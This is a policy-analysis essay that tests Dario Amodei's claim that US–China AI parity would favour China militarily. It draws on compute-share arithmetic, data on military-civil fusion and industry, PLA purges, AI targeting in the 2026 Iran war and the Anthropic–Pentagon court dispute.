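Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. In the same interview he argued that American companies had to keep their technological lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government had tightened its chip controls. So far the two presidents have agreed on ways to manage accidents and crises, but the race that might cause them continues. They plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

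### Inspections and stronger defences

Neither government has announced inspections of the other's AI projects. Inspections could reduce the optimism on both sides that worries Amodei and reassure a country that its rival was not about to pull far ahead. They might also do harm. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams that learn they are close to their rivals take fewer precautions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that checking on research slows the race during development but destabilizes the final stage, when one side might break out and finish alone.

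Inspections probably do less harm if inspectors confirm only that both countries are obeying a limit or following agreed safety rules, since that is what each side needs to know to keep its own promise. If inspectors report exactly how far each project has got, a government may also learn that this is its last chance to attack, or that it could take the lead by being a little less cautious.

Each country can improve its defences without an agreement with the other. In the earlier example of a first strike, each country could win 70 percent of the time by attacking first, and no split could prevent a war. If more secure computers and command networks cut that figure to 60 percent, each side would accept an even split, and peace would become barely possible.

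But defence may not keep its advantage. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest between AI attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. At first, an extra unit of defence can lower the danger more than an extra unit of attack raises it. As the defender spends more, however, extra attack becomes more effective relative to extra defence, and the defender's advantage can disappear.

Some defences would also make war more likely by making it less destructive. In Amodei's example, two countries that each expect to win 90 percent of the time can stay at peace if war would do each of them damage equal to 40 percent of the value of what they are disputing. If both built missile shields that reduced the expected damage to 20 percent, each would demand more than half, and no peaceful division would satisfy both.

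## Would parity favour the side that puts more into military use?

Amodei also fears parity because he thinks China "could direct more talent, capital, and focus" to military uses of AI and, with the help of its industry, take a commanding lead. His essay on chips offers no evidence for this. He writes that the Chinese government has behaved aggressively abroad and would be "far more unfettered" if it matched the United States in AI, but this is a prediction about how China would use its strength and gives no reason to think China would end up stronger.

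### Talent as a share of compute

Until now, a country that wanted better missiles had to train engineers for years and then persuade them to work on missiles instead of phones. With a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", most of the talent would be copies of a model, and whoever ran them could move a million copies from cancer research to missile design within hours. Chips would limit the number of copies, so the talent a country gives to military work would be roughly its total compute multiplied by the share it sets aside for that work.

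Suppose the United States and China have equal compute and can each run 50 million copies of a genius-level AI. If the United States assigns 5 percent of its copies to military work and China assigns 15 percent, the United States has 2.5 million copies doing military work and China has 7.5 million, three times as many.

Now suppose the United States has eleven times as much compute, the advantage Anthropic cites for a future with tighter chip controls. China can then run about 4.5 million copies in all. It would have to give 55 percent of them to military work to match America's 5 percent. If it gave 15 percent, it would have about 680,000 copies doing military work, roughly a quarter of the American number.

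| American compute compared with China's | Share China needs to match America's 5% | China's military effort if it gives 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 3 times America's |
| 2 times | 10% | 1.5 times |
| 3 times | 15% | Equal |
| 11 times | 55% | About a quarter |
| 20 times | 100% | About a seventh |

The 5 and 15 percent shares are illustrations, because neither government publishes a real figure. But with any similar shares, Amodei's fear applies mainly if the chip controls he advocates fail. If they work as well as Anthropic hopes, China would have to take more than half its chips from its companies, its hospitals and the training of its next model to keep up militarily.

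The share of its resources that a country puts into military use can also change quickly. American military spending rose from about 2 percent of national output in 1940 to almost 40 percent in 1944. In a long war, each country's total number of chips might matter more than how it had divided them in peacetime, provided the American government could get the chips that private companies own and rent to customers.

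### Why three times the effort is not three times the result

Designing a weapon is only part of the work of fielding it. Suppose a new drone takes 12 months to design, 12 to test, and 24 to put into production and teach soldiers to use. If tripling the AI effort cuts the design time to a third, the project takes 40 months instead of 48, a saving of one sixth.

The saving shrinks as AI gets better. If powerful AI had already cut the design stage to three months, tripling the effort would save at most two more months out of 39. AI might shorten the other stages too, for instance by replacing some flight tests with simulations. But somebody would still have to check the simulations against a real drone flying in wind while an enemy jams its radio. Amodei's claim is therefore stronger about factories than about talent.

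Software is the main exception. A cyberweapon needs no factory, so extra geniuses could produce results almost at once. Anthropic says that a government could field a new ability within weeks, and its examples are finding software flaws, coordinating drone swarms and autonomous targeting. That is plausible for finding software flaws, but the other two also need drones, sensors and missiles that can run the new software.

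Military AI also needs data that no company can collect from the internet, such as recordings of enemy submarines and radars. The people who could use the models also need access to them. An American official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect a model to an inbox. This is one anonymous person's impression of office work, but the difference is twelvefold, compared with a threefold difference between giving 5 and 15 percent of compute to military use.

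### Military-civil fusion

Beijing's main policy for putting civilian talent to military use is military-civil fusion, which aims to join civilian and military research and industry. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy. The policy is supposed to give China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), access to civilian technology and to expose state-owned arms companies to some competition. Chinese officials now use the term less often in public, though their goals seem unchanged.

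The best public evidence on how this works for AI is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. Of the 338 that won two or more, nearly three quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of these were founded after 2010. But 11 of the top 15 winners were state-owned companies or research institutions with long-standing military ties.

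The number of notices was about a fifth higher in May to December 2024 than in the same months of 2023. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion led the newer companies to take part. Some of those companies probably have undisclosed ties to the state.

The sums in the Chinese notices are small. The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, and similar ones with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Neither figure measures total spending, since the American agreements set upper limits and the Chinese notices leave out everything secret. But the notices do not show China spending more on military AI than the United States.

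They are better evidence of how many things the PLA wants to try. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years and found that it was seeking AI for every domain of war, including systems that advise commanders and algorithms that combine data from many sensors. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* adds drone swarms, ship tracking and deepfake tools. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, McFaul calls the "sheer ambition" surprising. However, a request for proposals shows only what an army would like to buy, and many such projects fail.

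Anthropic says the PLA has also bought systems built on DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with cyberattacks. Anyone can download these models, so Chinese suppliers compete on how fast they can adapt one for a military customer. The PLA can therefore get good AI quickly without forcing any company to cooperate. Every other army, including America's, can download the same models, at least until Chinese companies stop releasing their best ones.

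### Ships, drones and robots

China's industrial lead is easier to document. Chinese shipyards built more than half of the world's merchant tonnage in 2023, and American yards built about 0.1 percent. CSIS reported in *Ship Wars* (2025) that one Chinese state company built more commercial tonnage in 2024 than the entire American industry had since the Second World War. Many of the Chinese yards that build merchant ships also build warships. The Pentagon counted more than 370 ships and submarines in China's navy in 2024, when the US Navy had just under 300. But American ships are larger on average, and the United States has 11 aircraft carriers to China's three.

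The imbalance in small drones may matter more for AI, because a swarm needs so many of them. DJI, a Chinese company, had about 70 percent of the world market for commercial drones, according to estimates from around 2024. In November 2025 Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told Reuters that the army bought about 50,000 drones a year and wanted to buy at least a million over the next two to three years. But many of the motors, batteries and magnets in the world's drones come from China, which could stop selling them.

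China also has a large capacity for automated manufacturing. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54 percent of the world total. American factories installed about 34,000.

A shortage of munitions already limits American forces. CNN reported that the United States fired 100 to 150 THAAD missile interceptors, about a quarter of its stock, while defending Israel in the twelve-day war of June 2025. It was buying only about a dozen a year. In *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (2023), Seth Jones of CSIS wrote that in a war over Taiwan the United States would probably run out of some long-range precision missiles in less than a week. A million extra geniuses could design better missiles but could not replace the used ones within that week.

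Counting allies, as Amodei does, greatly narrows the gap in shipbuilding. South Korea and Japan together built over 40 percent of the world's merchant tonnage in 2023. The gap in robots narrows less, since the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany together installed fewer than half as many as China in 2024. South Korean and Japanese shipyards are also within range of Chinese missiles, and neither country has promised to join a war over Taiwan.

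This part of Amodei's claim holds up well. If the two countries had equally good AI and fought a long war, China could probably turn new designs into ships and drones faster than the United States. But that advantage comes from factories China already has, so it would exist even if China devoted no more of its AI to military work than the United States did.

### Money, experience and purges

The evidence on "capital" and "focus" is much less favourable to Amodei. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in 2024 the United States spent $997 billion on its armed forces, or 3.4 percent of its output, and China spent $314 billion, or 1.7 percent. Measured by share of output, the United States focuses on military power about twice as much as China does.

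China's military spending buys more because soldiers and steel cost less there, and its official budget omits some of that spending. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, produced one of the highest estimates, $711 billion for 2022, still slightly below the American budget. China could also spend a larger share on its military, and a government that faces no elections can probably do so with less resistance. But Amodei wrote only that China "could" direct more, and the figures show that it has not done so yet.

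Chinese forces have also not fought a major war since they invaded Vietnam in 1979. Exercises can replace some combat experience, but an army that has not tested its AI systems against an enemy may not know which of them work.

Purges have removed many of the PLA officers who would have to introduce the new systems. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli. Of the commission's seven members in 2022, only Xi and one general remained. If the corruption charges are true, the purges may eventually help the PLA buy better weapons. In the meantime, officers who have seen their superiors removed have good reason not to risk adopting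 an untested AI system.

Chinese officers have doubts of their own. The PLA's newspapers have complained for years of the "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their orders, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI. Their writers worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, weak testing and systems that commanders could not trust, and many thought China was behind the United States. Officers in any military may exaggerate weaknesses to get more money, and these articles came out before DeepSeek's success. But a better model would not solve most of the problems they describe.

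### AI in the war with Iran

American forces, by contrast, have used AI in a large war, the Iran war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven system combines satellite images with other intelligence and uses AI to help choose targets. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The PLA has done nothing comparable outside exercises.

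One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. American officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

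If old intelligence was the cause, a larger share of compute would not have saved the school, but people with the time and authority to question the target list might have. The war is good evidence that the United States can use AI on a large scale, but weaker evidence of how well the system would work against China, which could jam sensors, attack satellites and feed false data to a model far more effectively than Iran could.

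### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The day before the war began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The order followed months of argument over what the armed forces could do with Claude. The dispute is the best recent test of how freely a democracy can put private companies' AI to military use.

The companies had worked willingly with the military. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the US military and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and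 the analysis of foreign intelligence. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for companies that might expose the armed forces to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply what national defence needs. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth applied the label under two laws.

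The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also argued that a restricted model might stop working during an operation. Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI could do. The company accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

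Two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that Anthropic could not access Claude once the Pentagon was running it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other AI models. She also thought it made little sense for the government to call Anthropic a saboteur days after threatening to treat it as essential. She blocked the government-wide ban and the order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was likely to appeal.

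On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered necessary (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In May the same two judges had already doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

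The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but contractors can still use Claude for everything else. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

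Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon somewhat but did not cut off its access to leading models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other suppliers by 10 September. He also said that users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, though he had good reason to make the switch sound easy. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal for unclassified work on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). One company cannot stop the American government from using AI in war as long as its competitors have models about as good and are willing to sell them.

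That could change if AI research sped up so much that one company pulled far ahead of the others. The government might then try to force it to cooperate, and no court has decided whether the Defense Production Act allows this. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, so a company's own employees might also resist a demand for unrestricted use.

Punishing a company may make others more obedient, or it may make them avoid military work. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in business. It argues that the appeals court's ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former officials from both parties warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge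 D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, argued with the US government in public for months and then won in court, which a Chinese company could hardly have done. To that extent Amodei is right that Beijing can direct private AI more freely than Washington can. But Anthropic objected to two uses of Claude, not to military work in general, and the Pentagon soon found other suppliers. The difference between the two systems looks too small to triple one country's military effort.

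### Horowitz on who profits from a military innovation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose testimony on undersea systems favoured China's industry, has a general theory of which countries gain from new ways of fighting. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) he argues that it depends on how much money and organisational change the new way of fighting requires. The money depends on the cost of each unit and on whether civilian buyers share the expense of development. The organisational change is how far an armed force has to alter its training, its promotions and its idea of its main job. Horowitz expects change to come more easily to forces that spend a good deal on experiments, define their job by its purpose instead of a favourite weapon, and are young enough to have few entrenched interests.

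Aircraft carriers needed both money and organisational change. By 1918 Britain had the first ships that aircraft could both take off from and land on, but the American and Japanese navies gained most from carriers. Britain had put its naval aircraft under the air force, which cared more about bombers, and its admirals kept treating carriers mainly as support for battleships. Suicide bombing cost almost nothing, but older groups with established methods and leaders, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it, while newer groups did.

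France in 1940 comes close to the parity that Amodei imagines, though it is not one of Horowitz's main cases. France and Britain had at least as many tanks as Germany, and some French tanks had thicker armour and better guns, but Germany defeated France in six weeks. Germany had concentrated its tanks in divisions with their own infantry and artillery, put radios in most of the tanks, and let commanders act without waiting for orders.

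Customers and investors pay most of the cost of developing AI models, so both countries' armed forces can use them for far less than they cost to build. Drones, ships and missiles still take a great deal of money and factory space, and China's industry gives it a large advantage in producing them.

Organisational change is harder to judge. The American services are old and successful, and many senior officers made their careers in piloted aircraft and large ships. But the services have recent wars to learn from, and in Iran they used AI to help choose targets. Xi can reorganise the PLA by decree, as he did in 2024 when he broke up an eight-year-old force for space, cyber and electronic warfare. But a leader who doesn't trust his generals may want AI mainly to tighten control from Beijing, and so lose much of the speed it could give commanders in the field.

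On this theory, China would need to do more than put a larger share of its compute into military use to gain a commanding lead from parity. Beijing can order chips to be used for military work, but finding out what they were good for would take years of exercises in which officers were free to report failures. China's best chance would be a war long enough for its factories to make up for its army's mistakes.
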